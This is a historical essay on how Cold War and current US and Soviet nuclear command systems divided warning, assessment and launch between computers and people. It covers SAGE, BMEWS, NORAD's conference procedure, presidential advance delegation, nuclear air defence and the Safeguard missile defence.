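# Automated decision aids in nuclear command, and why people kept the launch decision

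## Warning, decision and launch: the background

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and equipment that warn of a nuclear attack, support decisions about how to respond, and carry orders to nuclear forces. From the 1950s on, the United States and the Soviet Union used computers to detect attacks, sort warnings, plan strikes and pass on launch orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, estimates that the American side alone now relies on about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. For the history of human control, how closely any of these systems was involved in the decision to launch matters more than how many there are.

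### From sensor to missile

A launch in answer to an attack has five steps: detection, assessment, decision, transmission of the order, and the launch itself.

Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and some minutes later large radars on the ground detect the missiles as they climb into view. People then have to judge whether these signals mean an attack. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how this is done in the United States. Warning officers look for the same event in two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other at the same moment. They then bring senior people into a series of scripted conference calls. The first call assesses the warning data, a later one confirms the details of the attack and reviews the options, and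 a final one oversees the sending of orders. During the Cold War, the United States also kept the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which assessed attacks, separate from the Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out the response, so that an alarm in the first could not lead directly to a launch by the second.

The decision to launch belongs to the president alone. A military aide carries a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes on a card and chooses from prepared strikes. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said that this system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision." Davis (2019) quotes him with some disapproval in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* The Pentagon's command centre then turns the president's choice into an emergency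 action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it by several routes at once. One route, very low frequency radio from aircraft that trail long wire antennas, reaches submarines under water. Launch crews check the message and fire their missiles, which nobody can call back after launch.

The Soviet chain served the same purpose with poorer equipment. John Borrie, a disarmament researcher, notes in his chapter of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) that Soviet warning satellites were less capable and less durable than American ones and that the ground radars covered less of the sky. The Soviets did not always have a second, independent sensor to check the first.

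### The time available

A country that wants to fire before the enemy's warheads land has to complete all five steps within the missile's flight time. A long-range missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on nuclear forces. Analysts estimate that the mechanical and administrative steps leave the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Bruce Blair, a Princeton disarmament specialist and former launch control officer, gave about the same figure in The Japan Times (2017). These figures are estimates of the remaining time, since no president has ever had to make this decision. The other steps probably take about as long whatever the missile's range, so a shorter flight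 mostly reduces the president's time to decide.

*Launch on warning* means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads arrive. The option appeals most to countries with missiles in silos, because the enemy knows where the silos are. Declassified papers at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that the first American missile-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, enough for a rudimentary launch-on-warning capability. Infrared satellites strengthened that capability in the early 1970s.

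Missiles made computers very hard to avoid. Radar could give hours of warning of a bomber raid, and in that time officers could plot tracks and telephone one another. With missiles, they had minutes to combine readings from satellites and from radars on different continents, throw out the false ones, estimate what was under attack and get the result to a president who might be asleep. Borrie, in Boulanin's volume, concludes that under such pressure some automation was necessary to get the warning to the people who had to decide. Sorting the data faster also left them more time for the decision. From 1960 the United States had a single war plan for massive strikes across the Soviet bloc and China, which also required automated systems to coordinate the forces and help send out the orders.

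Hays describes two slower alternatives to launch on warning. A country can launch after the first nuclear detonations, or ride out the whole attack and then retaliate. Riding it out requires a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which missile submarines hidden at sea can provide. Someone with the authority to order the launch must also survive, unless leaders have arranged *advance delegation*, which gives subordinates permission beforehand to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The British prime minister's "letters of last resort", which instruct submarine captains in case all communications fail, come close to advance delegation. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines operate under anything similar.

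The case for launching early rests on doubt about the second strike. Davis, who worked on nuclear forces in the Pentagon during the Cold War, recalls that the most credible assessments of the mid-1980s found that devastating retaliation was assured whatever the Soviet Union did first. Yet the worry persisted that generals in a crisis would tell the president to launch at once, because nobody could be certain the command system would survive and a late, ragged attack would achieve less. Davis thinks a president could now reasonably delay a response for many hours. He also believes launching under attack was the operational default in the Cold War, although policymakers did not intend it to be.

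Current American policy is harder to determine. Hays reports that operational plans contain elements of all three courses and that Washington deliberately keeps the mixture vague to keep an attacker uncertain. The option of a quick launch has remained despite criticism. George W. Bush, as a candidate, warned of "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch", and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for such launches, but the National Security Archive (2019) points out that neither changed the posture in office.

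### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise. American officials call this the "always/never" rule. They call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

Preventing unauthorized launches can conflict with ensuring that genuine orders are carried out. A coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer, but it can also fail when leaders order a launch. If leaders give the codes to lower commanders, retaliation is more certain even if the capital is destroyed, but more people could fire without an order. Warning sensors involve a similar tradeoff, since those set to respond to faint signals miss few attacks but produce more false alarms.

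Automation can serve either requirement. A coded lock helps prevent unauthorized launch ("never"), and a relay that passes on orders when the usual lines are dead helps authorized orders get through ("always"). Knowing that part of a nuclear system was automatic is therefore very little help in judging whether people had lost control of it.

### Machines and people

A *decision aid* gathers, sorts or interprets information for the person making a decision, or proposes an action to them. One example is a radar computer that estimates where incoming warheads will land. In *automation*, a machine performs a task by following fixed rules, as an airliner's autopilot does when it holds a set height. *Autonomy* is a machine's capacity to choose among actions based on its own assessment of the situation, without a person's intervention. A sentry gun that uses motion detectors to find its own targets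 has some autonomy.

Specialists disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, report that the literature usually reserves "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn. By that standard, hardly any Cold War system qualifies. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, also apply the word to rule-based systems that carry out a task on their own, and they note that militaries have used rule-based systems in nuclear operations for decades. The broader usage is more useful for comparing old machines with new ones because it depends on what a machine may do, not how it was built. Autonomy can also differ between functions within a single weapon. Firlej and Taeihagh give the example of a precision-guided munition that steers and detonates itself but strikes a target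 that a person chose. They also describe a sentry gun that finds the target itself but whose trigger is not autonomous.

Three terms describe a person's role in an automated system. With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot act until a person commands it to, as when a missile stays in its silo until a crew turns its keys. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An example is a ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles while an officer with a cut-off switch supervises. With a *human out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can intervene, as with a homing torpedo that has lost contact with its submarine.

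A person in the loop may still add nothing because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should cast doubt on it. For example, a doctor might follow a diagnostic program despite a patient's plain symptoms. Horowitz and colleagues fear that users of warning and command systems could defer to them in the same way during a crisis. They also expect the countries most willing to run such risks to be those that fear for their second-strike capability.

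### Two claims and three questions

People who draw lessons for military AI from the history of nuclear command often claim that past nuclear systems had less autonomy than modern conventional weapons, and that a person always kept direct control of launch.

Borrie's chapter in Boulanin's volume supports both, with reservations. He finds little in Cold War nuclear systems that he would call autonomous, and he compares the whole apparatus to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and early warning, and the other is everything that follows the decision, from sending the order to the missile's flight. Both are heavily automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision, where human judgement has prevailed, as far as outsiders know. Borrie worries that automation will spread into this middle stage from both ends until no human judgement is left between them.

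The dumb-bell is a very good sketch of where the computers stood, but it slightly overstates the human role in the middle. Radar computers that estimated the size and aim of an attack were already doing part of the assessment, and Borrie makes an exception for missile defence, where both superpowers were more willing to let machines decide. He also counts Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation even after an attack on the leadership, as human control only if it is treated as a form of advance delegation. Some writers use the names Dead Hand and Perimeter for the same system, but Borrie uses Perimeter only for the signal rockets that would have radioed launch orders to the missiles.

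Testing the claim of direct human control requires separating three conditions. A launch must require a human act, the person who performs it must be able to refuse, and that person must have information besides what the machine supplies. Direct control in the full sense requires all three, along with enough time to make use of them.

An American launch crew is a human in the loop, since no missile ordinarily leaves its silo unless the crew acts. But the crew has trained to carry out any valid order, and in its bunker it knows little beyond the code it has just received. Borrie cites Blair's view that such crews, with preset instructions to launch if certain conditions hold, are really part of an automated system. The president, by contrast, has full authority to refuse, but lacks a second source of information, because nearly everything he knows about the attack in those few minutes has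 come through the same sensors, computers and conference calls. Someone lower in the chain of command may have better grounds for doubt, like the Soviet watch officer in 1983 who distrusted an alarm because it showed only five missiles.

In talks on autonomous weapons, an American delegation said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a machine's recommendations exercises little if any judgement, as Firlej and Taeihagh record. On nuclear weapons, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that a human would stay in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. If taken literally, his promise covers warning as well as the decision itself, but it concerns future systems and is not evidence of how earlier ones worked.

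### The evidence and its gaps

The evidence is uneven. Official handbooks and congressional briefings explain the structure of the American system, and declassified papers give much more detail. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) is a classified history, written for a defence research institute, that the government has since released. Inquiries into false alarms record what machines and people did under pressure. Evidence about the Soviet system depends much more on the memories of former officers and designers, whose accounts differ. Experiments can test for habits such as automation bias, but the volunteers know that no real missile will be launched. Secrecy mostly hides the details needed to answer the three questions: the exact rules in the warning software, the conditions attached to delegated authority,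 and the instructions that crews would follow in a real crisis. Hays notes that the Pentagon classifies even its directives for certifying nuclear command equipment. A lack of public evidence for automatic launch does not prove much either, because the Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Dead Hand, even though doing so might have helped to deter an attack.

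## Design documents: American warning and command computers

The American record is strongest on equipment. Official historians and government auditors documented each system's inputs and outputs and which officer received the results, and the government has released much of this material. We can therefore tell fairly exactly where each machine stopped and a person took over.

### SAGE, the air-defence computers

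SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of computers that helped the Air Force defend North America against Soviet bombers. In 1953 the Air Force hired MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to build a trial version on Cape Cod. Wainstein and colleagues write that the laboratory converted radar sightings to digital form and sent them over special lines to a computer, which stored them. Programs then let the commander retrieve "the up-to-date picture he needed to make his battle decisions".

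In the full system, each direction centre had two huge vacuum-tube computers, one running and one on standby. The running computer joined successive radar returns from the same aircraft into a track and drew the tracks on operators' screens. Operators compared each track with the flight plans on file and labelled it friendly, unknown or hostile. When an officer assigned a fighter or missile to a hostile track, the computer calculated an intercept course and radioed steering instructions, in some cases to weapons with nuclear warheads. SAGE therefore automated tracking and steering, and served as a decision aid for identifying aircraft and choosing weapons. Volmar's history of these systems, *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2019), also describes the computers as assisting human operators.

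Under the mid-1950s rules described by Wainstein and colleagues, air-defence forces could fire as soon as their command had positively identified an aircraft as hostile. The same warning sent Strategic Air Command's bombers to launching points, where they waited for an order that only the president could release. Identifying an aircraft as hostile could therefore lead to shooting over North America with no further decision in Washington, but could not by itself lead to a strike on the Soviet Union.

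The Army and the Air Force fought over who would command through these computers. In 1955 the Army refused to let SAGE control its anti-aircraft guns and Nike missiles, arguing that Air Force control would weaken them. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, imposed a compromise in June 1956. SAGE would control all air-defence weapons, but its commands would reach Army batteries through the Army's own computer system, Missile Master.

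Volmar argues that problems and solutions arose separately inside a large bureaucracy and then combined unpredictably. In his account, the Air Force did not start from the problem of nuclear war and work out that it needed a computer. If he is right, the division of labour at the SAGE consoles reflects what engineers could build and officers would accept in the 1950s, and is very little evidence of a considered policy on what machines should be allowed to decide.

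Some secondary accounts describe SAGE as obsolete almost at once, while others describe it as in service into the 1980s. There is a good case for both, because parts of the system ran for 25 years but the complete network lasted only a year or two. The first sector, New York, became operational on 26 June 1958, and Wainstein and colleagues date the completion of the basic network to December 1961. Volmar finds that five centres had shut by 1963, each after four years of operation or less. Further closures later in the 1960s left six centres, which ran until 1983.

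Soviet missiles were the main reason for SAGE's early decline. SAGE could not defend against them, and a handful could have wrecked its conspicuous blockhouses. The Air Force planned hardened underground replacements but cancelled them in March 1960. SAGE's work continued after 1983. *Attack Warning* (1986), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists regional centres whose computers processed air-defence radar data and controlled the interception of enemy aircraft.

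### Missile warning

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, or BMEWS, was a chain of three large radar stations facing the Soviet Union across the Arctic. Wainstein and colleagues show that the Air Force planned it to detect missiles from the start, although Hays groups it with SAGE as a system first aimed at bombers. The defence secretary gave initial approval in January 1958, three months after Sputnik. The first station, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960, and stations in Alaska and northern England followed.

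The radars watched fixed, fan-shaped sections of the sky. When an object passed through them, computers calculated its path and predicted where it would land, and a display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed the result. This prediction was the computers' main contribution, because a person looking at raw echoes could not have produced it in time. Officers could also use it to check an alarm. Five days after Thule opened, the radar picked up echoes from the moon, which the system flagged as a possible missile threat. The system predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false.

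Air Force headquarters rejected a plan to send BMEWS data on missile raids straight from the radar site to Strategic Air Command, a decision that mattered a good deal for human control. Strategic Air Command would get the data from NORAD instead, so the separation between the two commands extended to the data lines.

The Air Force also built the Bomb Alarm System to report nuclear explosions, and accepted it in February 1961. It covered 97 places in the United States, including bomber bases, as well as the BMEWS sites at Thule and in Alaska. Three optical sensors around each target were designed to detect the heat of a detonation, and telegraph lines carried their signals to control centres and on to the military users. The system had frequent outages and false alarms. It could show commanders where bombs had gone off and how intense the attack was, but it had no part in ordering a response.

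The Air Force launched its first test vehicles for infrared missile-warning satellites in 1960, and by 1970 the first Defense Support Program satellite was adding worldwide coverage. By then the sensors produced far more data than NORAD's computers could comfortably handle.

Pearson (2000), in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, describes the replacement, which the Air Force began planning in 1968. The Pentagon insisted that NORAD use its standard Honeywell computers, which were essentially business machines. They processed jobs in batches, but missile warning requires an answer within seconds, so programmers had to rework the software at great expense. In September 1979, NORAD declared that the new system had reached "equivalent operational capability", a standard invented for the purpose. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that the system still fell short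 of what the warning mission required, and blamed poor management and unsuitable computers.

Pearson also describes the messages these computers sent, which show a weak point in human control. NORAD's equipment continuously transmitted a routine message of zeros to the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate site and Strategic Air Command, to prove that the lines were working. When the sensors reported something, real numbers replaced the zeros, and duty officers at the receiving end reacted. After false warnings in June 1980, NORAD required its commander to approve every outgoing warning and gave its staff displays of what they were transmitting, which they had not had before. The new rule implies that numbers could previously go from NORAD's computers to Strategic Air Command without anyone at NORAD approving them, so that people checked them only at the receiving end.

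### Two sensors, three conferences

Specialists use the term "dual phenomenology" for checking a warning against two different kinds of sensor. The published evidence describes guidance for people who have to make a judgement, not a lock that blocks the next step until a satellite and a radar agree. Hays finds no unclassified government document that uses the term. In the official wording he quotes, two such sources "help clarify the operational situation" and give an assessment the highest credibility.

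The date of the requirement is also uncertain. Hays presents the wording as the Pentagon's response to the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, but he quotes it from a handbook revised in 2020 and seems to date the practice itself somewhat earlier. The safest conclusion is that officers were comparing different sensors by 1980 and that the requirement became more explicit later.

Submarine-launched missiles made the practice harder to maintain because they could arrive so quickly. Pearson explains that BMEWS sent its data only to NORAD, while the satellites and the newer coastal radars also sent raw data straight to the Pentagon's two command centres and to Strategic Air Command. Officers there had two displays of the same attack, one from NORAD and one from the sensors. Comparing them could expose a fault in NORAD's computers, as it did in June 1980, but not a faulty sensor, because the same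 bad reading would appear on both displays.

Around 1980 the conference calls that followed a warning had three levels:

- A *missile display conference* connected the duty officers at the command posts, who looked at the data and decided whether North America was in danger.
- A *threat assessment conference* added senior commanders, including the head of Strategic Air Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They tried to establish what the threat was and took first steps to protect the forces, such as getting bomber crews to their aircraft.
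- A *missile attack conference* brought in the president and the most senior officials.

Pearson reports that officers held 3,703 missile display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, nearly seven a day. Satellites picked up fires, gas explosions and reflected sunlight as well as rockets, and somebody had to look at all of them. Only four cases, about one in every 900, went on to a threat assessment conference. As far as is known, nobody has ever convened a missile attack conference.

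These figures are some of the best evidence that people in the middle of the chain made real decisions. The sensors and computers raised possible alarms every day, and duty officers dismissed almost all of them within minutes. Officers could also act on a machine's report before the president knew about it. A threat assessment conference was enough for them to send crews to their bombers and start the engines. Those steps were reversible, which is presumably why the procedure allowed them at that level.

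### Carrying the order

Once a president had decided, another set of machines had the simpler task of moving the order from one group of people to another without losing or altering it.

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System linked Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska with its bases and missile crews. Bases reported the readiness of their bombers and missiles, and computers tallied and displayed the results. Headquarters sent orders over the same network. The command needed such a system because it was keeping more and more of its force on 15-minute alert and could no longer track it by telephone and wall chart. The system did not pick targets or decide when to attack. Controllers entered the orders, and crews had to check and act on them.

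Some secondary accounts date the system to 1963 and others to 1968. Wainstein and colleagues, who call it the SAC Control System, or 465L, treat it as the prime example of the period's troubled projects, with false starts, technical problems and a change in the basic concept by 1960. Given that history, the two dates could easily refer to early equipment and the finished network, and the system's change of name adds to the confusion. The later date is probably better for the complete system, but the declassified history of its early troubles does not prove it.

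The Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from the early 1960s to 1991, was a last resort for sending launch orders if an attack destroyed the ordinary lines. The Air Force took a rocket, later a Minuteman missile, and replaced the warhead with a recorder and a radio transmitter. In an emergency, the rocket would broadcast a recorded launch order to bombers, submarines and missile crews as it flew. It resembled the signal rockets of the Soviet Perimeter system. The device itself only transmitted orders, though. A person had to record the message, a crew had to launch the rocket, and the crews who heard the broadcast had to authenticate it before acting.

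Radio links could also replace the people nearest to the missiles. From the later 1960s, officers aboard an airborne command post could launch Minuteman missiles directly if the underground control centres had gone silent. The silo had no crew, and its electronics carried out any valid command, so the officers in the aircraft, rather than a crew in a bunker, took the last human action before launch.

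*Rapid retargeting* let crews assign new targets to missiles more quickly. Early Minuteman missiles stored a small number of targets, and adding a new one meant sending a team to the silo, which could take most of a day. In the 1970s the Air Force installed equipment that let the crew send new target data to the missile by cable in well under an hour. Published timings vary, so the large reduction is more certain than the exact times. New consoles made the process faster again in the 1990s. People still selected the targets, and the computers turned each selection into guidance data and loaded it. Faster retargeting gave a president more options than a plan fixed months before, but it also let planners add options during a crisis, when there was the least time to examine them.

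### A warning around 1980, minute by minute

The timetable below follows one warning of an attack by Soviet land-based missiles, with the steps in the order given by the procedures described above. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* adds the first steps, in which sensors transmitted launch data automatically and NORAD's command director immediately contacted the sensor sites. The times are estimates based on a 30-minute missile flight, about 15 minutes of radar warning and less than 10 minutes for the president. Everything after the missile attack conference is a reconstruction, because no warning ever went beyond that stage.

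| Minute | What happens | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Missiles leave their silos, and a satellite detects the heat of their engines. | Machine |
| 1–2 | The sensor network sends the launch data to NORAD. | Machine |
| 2–3 | NORAD's computers display the launch and pass numbers to the other command posts. | Machine |
| 3–5 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference. NORAD's command director contacts the sensor sites and gives a first judgement. | Person |
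| 5–8 | NORAD's commander calls a threat assessment conference. Bomber crews go to their aircraft on orders from Strategic Air Command. | Person |
| About 15 | BMEWS detects the missiles, and computers predict where they will land. | Machine |
| 15–17 | NORAD's commander judges whether radar and satellite agree. A missile attack conference brings in the president. | Person |
| 17–24 | The president hears the assessment and the options, and orders a strike or does not. | Person |
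| 24–26 | Officers prepare the coded order, and communications networks carry it. | Person, then machine |
| 26–28 | Launch crews compare the order with sealed codes, and two officers turn their keys. | Person |
| 28–29 | The launch equipment runs through its sequence, and the missiles leave. | Machine |
| 30 | The first Soviet warheads land. | |

No computer output in this chain starts a launch by itself. People have to act at least five times between the satellite's signal and the missile's departure. The satellite report reaches NORAD by the third minute, but the radar, the second sensor, provides no data until about the fifteenth. Officers who waited for it would use up 12 of the 30 minutes. They could have called the president earlier on the satellite report alone, giving him much more time to think but much weaker evidence that the warning was real.

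NORAD's commander in Colorado could contact sensor sites, compare displays and ask whether a radar had been malfunctioning all week. In practice, much of the president's freedom to refuse to launch depended on the commander's willingness to say he was unsure about a warning.

A submarine attack would have left no time for most of the steps in the middle of the table. Strategic Air Command's officers once saw a display of missiles that appeared to be three minutes away. That was too little time for a threat assessment conference, let alone a presidential decision, so the practical choices were to protect the bombers or to absorb the first explosions and respond afterwards.

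### The same chain in 2026

The sequence of steps is much the same today, but the organisations and equipment have changed. US Strategic Command replaced Strategic Air Command in 1992. Newer infrared satellites give the first indication of a launch, and Hays thinks their report alone might be reason enough to wake the president. Protected communications satellites carry orders alongside the older radio links. Strategic Command can also adapt its plans during a crisis, so the president is less tied to prepared strikes than in 1980. Coverage has not improved everywhere, because the Pentagon has closed the south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia.

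The larger change is that the Pentagon is adding many smaller satellites, in several orbits, to the few large ones it relied on before. Its main warning satellites have passed a formal certification meant to ensure that they perform exactly as intended in nuclear command, but Hays points out that the new constellations have not. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give a reading from an uncertified satellite. If software does this before an officer sees the result, it will take over part of the judgement that duty officers made in the conferences of 1980.

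Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect artificial intelligence to enter at this point, combining data from many sensors to confirm threats faster and reduce false alarms. They think such work is probably under way already. Their evidence is Strategic Command's stated priorities and some public partnerships between AI companies and the nuclear laboratories, which is suggestive but does not show that any such system is installed. In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's order. That wording offers much less protection to the assessment that comes before the order than to its execution.

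### How operators behaved

A wiring diagram shows that a person stood between a sensor and a weapon, but not whether that person looked carefully, trusted the screen too much or had stopped listening to the alarm. Similarly, over 3,703 conferences, duty officers may have become skilled at spotting a harmless signal, or they may have come to expect one, and the totals are consistent with either.

Tests can also mislead. Volmar quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who concluded that SAGE was easy to jam and that the Air Force "fudged" tests under combat conditions to hide the system's flaws. Volmar thinks Edwards got some facts wrong but accepts his general criticism. No test could show what a president would do. Wainstein and colleagues wrote that the country had come to depend on advanced technology for warnings "whose implications human decisionmakers were nevertheless not fully prepared to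 accept".

One early trial recorded how operators reacted to their equipment. In the summer of 1958 the Air Force sent bombers and tankers on 73 flights across the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars in the far north. The main search radars detected every flight, but their automatic alarm went off about 9,750 times, and only 14 per cent of the alarms were genuine. Cloud formations, ice and electronic interference probably caused many of the rest. A second type of radar, built to cover low altitudes, at times gave four false alarms a minute, and the operators lost confidence in it. Some operators reported nothing when the aircraft came over, and other people had to report their targets for them.

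## Nuclear-armed defences and advance delegation

The claim that a person always controlled launch is weakest for weapons meant to shoot down bombers and missiles. Many of these weapons carried nuclear warheads, and their crews would have had minutes or seconds to use them. Borrie, writing in Boulanin's volume, makes an exception for missile defence. Defence against bombers raises a different problem, because a president delegated the launch decision to officers, rather than to a computer, years before any attack.

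### BOMARC and nuclear air defence

Anti-aircraft weapons of the 1950s could not reliably hit fast, high-flying bombers. A small nuclear warhead made up for poor aim, and its supporters argued that it would destroy the enemy's bombs along with the aircraft. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), a collection of declassified papers, shows that air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal by 1961. Fighters carried the Genie rocket, Army batteries had the Nike-Hercules missile, and the Air Force had the BOMARC missile.

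BOMARC was the most dependent on computers. It was essentially a pilotless fighter. A rocket lifted it out of its shelter, and ramjet engines then carried it for up to a few hundred miles. A SAGE officer assigned it to a target and the computer steered it by radio, as with other interceptors. For the last few miles, a small radar in its nose guided it to the bomber, and a fuze detonated the warhead when it got close enough.

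The officer chose the target and committed the missile, the computer set its course, and the fuze determined when it exploded. The officer could refuse to fire, but he had little information on which to base that decision. A fighter crew with a Genie had at least some chance of seeing the other aircraft before firing, while the officer at the console mainly had a file of flight plans to check the radar track against.

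In the worst BOMARC accident, in June 1960, a pressurized helium tank burst in a launch shelter in New Jersey and fire engulfed one missile. The accident did not involve automated decision aids or advance delegation. The base had passed an inspection of its nuclear safety procedures four days earlier. A response team found no radiation outside the base.

### Permission to fire without asking

President Dwight Eisenhower had approved the use of these weapons in advance. In February 1955 a panel led by James Killian, the president of MIT, advised him to make nuclear warheads "the major armament" of American air defence. The panel wanted to engage bombers as far as possible from their targets, and thought the time after detection would be too short and too hectic to get permission. It therefore recommended "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads".

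Eisenhower gave that authority on 18 April 1956. Two years later, James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, explained in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that it covered defence against air attack over the United States and its territories and in the coastal zones where aircraft had to identify themselves. Another item in his list remains secret. The authorization was still in force when he wrote.

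The government meant to keep the arrangement secret, but General Earle Partridge, who commanded the country's air defences, described it to a news magazine in September 1957. He said Eisenhower had approved the use of any weapon "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". Partridge did not have to wire Washington first, though he expected to "be on the phone talking to people when the thing went off". According to the National Security Archive, hardly anyone noticed until the New York Times repeated the story a year later. The Pentagon then tightened its rules on talking to the press.

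If Partridge described the rule correctly, labelling a track "hostile" could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Officers applied that label to tracks that SAGE had assembled. It is unclear from the published papers how far below Partridge the authority extended. Bright suggests that air-defence weapons may have been among the most dangerous in the arsenal, because they were numerous and widely dispersed, and officers could use them without asking permission.

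During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, senior defence officials wanted to answer any bomber attack with conventional weapons alone, but did not realize how heavily the plans and deployments relied on nuclear ones. A president can withdraw advance permission to use nuclear weapons, but that helps much less if the forces have few conventional weapons.

### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

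Eisenhower also gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons for purposes other than air defence. On 22 May 1957 he approved general guidelines, and officials then spent more than two years turning them into instructions for individual commanders. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that early drafts covered sea or air attacks on American territory that left no time for consultation. Wellerstein's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (2020) reports that a February 1957 draft required an immediate report to the president after any use.

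The government released most of the final instructions in 2001. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the events that could justify a commander in acting alone:

- a submarine launching missiles at the United States
- an attack by missiles or aircraft on a major American force
- a major assault by Soviet or Chinese forces on an area abroad that major American forces occupied
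- a nuclear attack on the United States itself

One of these events alone did not permit a commander to act. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Atlantic commander that he could act when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" something the censors have removed, almost certainly a decision by the president. The permission also lapsed as soon as anyone could reach the president or his successor. The version for Strategic Air Command, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, has a clause that covers a case in which a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred", officers have authenticated it by approved procedures, and they cannot reach the Joint Chiefs. The action the commander could then take is still secret. The wording suggests that, for this clause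 at least, a radar warning would not have been enough.

The conditions were looser abroad. Burr points out that the instructions did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet armies had overrun American troops in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

The separate authority for air defence did not change. By Partridge's account, it applied whenever a hostile aircraft was present, even if the president could be reached. This made it narrower in purpose and much easier to trigger.

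The documents suggest that John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept Eisenhower's instructions in force. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said in 1998 that some elements of advance delegation still existed. The White House declined to comment. This is weak evidence that the practice survived into the 1990s, and it doesn't show whether any of it remains today.

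### A commander is not a program

Advance delegation relies on commanders to interpret the president's instructions, which automatic launch does not, although it is sometimes treated as a step towards automatic launch because in both cases the president settles the response before the attack. Eisenhower was careful about who would hold the authority and how they would understand it. He worried that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he tightened the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He expected only six or seven senior commanders to read the instructions. In November 1959 he asked the deputy secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the text.

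These precautions work only on people, because a commander with permission to fire can still decide not to. He can notice that the reports of an attack make no sense, or that Eisenhower did not have this situation in mind. A computer programmed with the same conditions will respond whenever its inputs match them, even in cases its programmers did not foresee.

Delegation takes the decision to use nuclear weapons away from the only elected official in the chain and gives it to someone who may know less about the political situation. The published instructions therefore contradict the claim that the president always controlled nuclear use. Nothing in the released text gives a computer the authority to fire, so it is still consistent with a person always having had control, though some of the text remains secret.

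### Safeguard

Missile defence left much less time. Safeguard was an American system for protecting Minuteman missile silos against Soviet warheads. The first plan allowed up to twelve sites, but the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, along with related decisions in Washington, reduced this to one site in North Dakota, with a command centre in Colorado. The site operated at full strength for only a few months, in 1975 and early 1976. Its interceptors were all nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Spartan and Sprint antiballistic missiles* lists 30 Spartans and about 60 Sprints, while the U.S. Army's *SMDC History* gives a total of 100 interceptors.

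Bell Laboratories, the main designer, wrote a history of the project that describes in unusual detail how work was divided between people and computers. A long-range radar searched the northern sky, and its computer calculated the paths of incoming warheads and sent those paths to the missile site. A second radar there tracked the warheads and guided the interceptors. The Spartan interceptor carried a large warhead and was used above the atmosphere, while Sprint carried a small one and was used against anything that got past Spartan. Sprint's operators waited until the air had stripped away the decoys, which made the target clearer but left less than a minute for the interception.

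The computers handled nearly all of this. According to *Chapter 11. Data Processing System*, they identified and tracked the threat, allocated interceptors, calculated the intercept point, and generated the launch and steering orders. They also had to send the radar new commands every few milliseconds.

People controlled the release, which had two parts. In the first, according to *Chapter 12. Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, officers in the combat operations centre inside Cheyenne Mountain entered a coded message called Nuclear Employment Authority once the president had authorized nuclear use. This made all the interceptors available. In the second, officers at the adjoining missile defence centre sent another coded message to a switch in each missile's underground cell. The switch kept the firing circuits disconnected until the message arrived, so a software fault alone should not have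 been able to launch a missile. Each part used two control units, presumably so that no officer could act alone, and officers could reverse either part with further messages.

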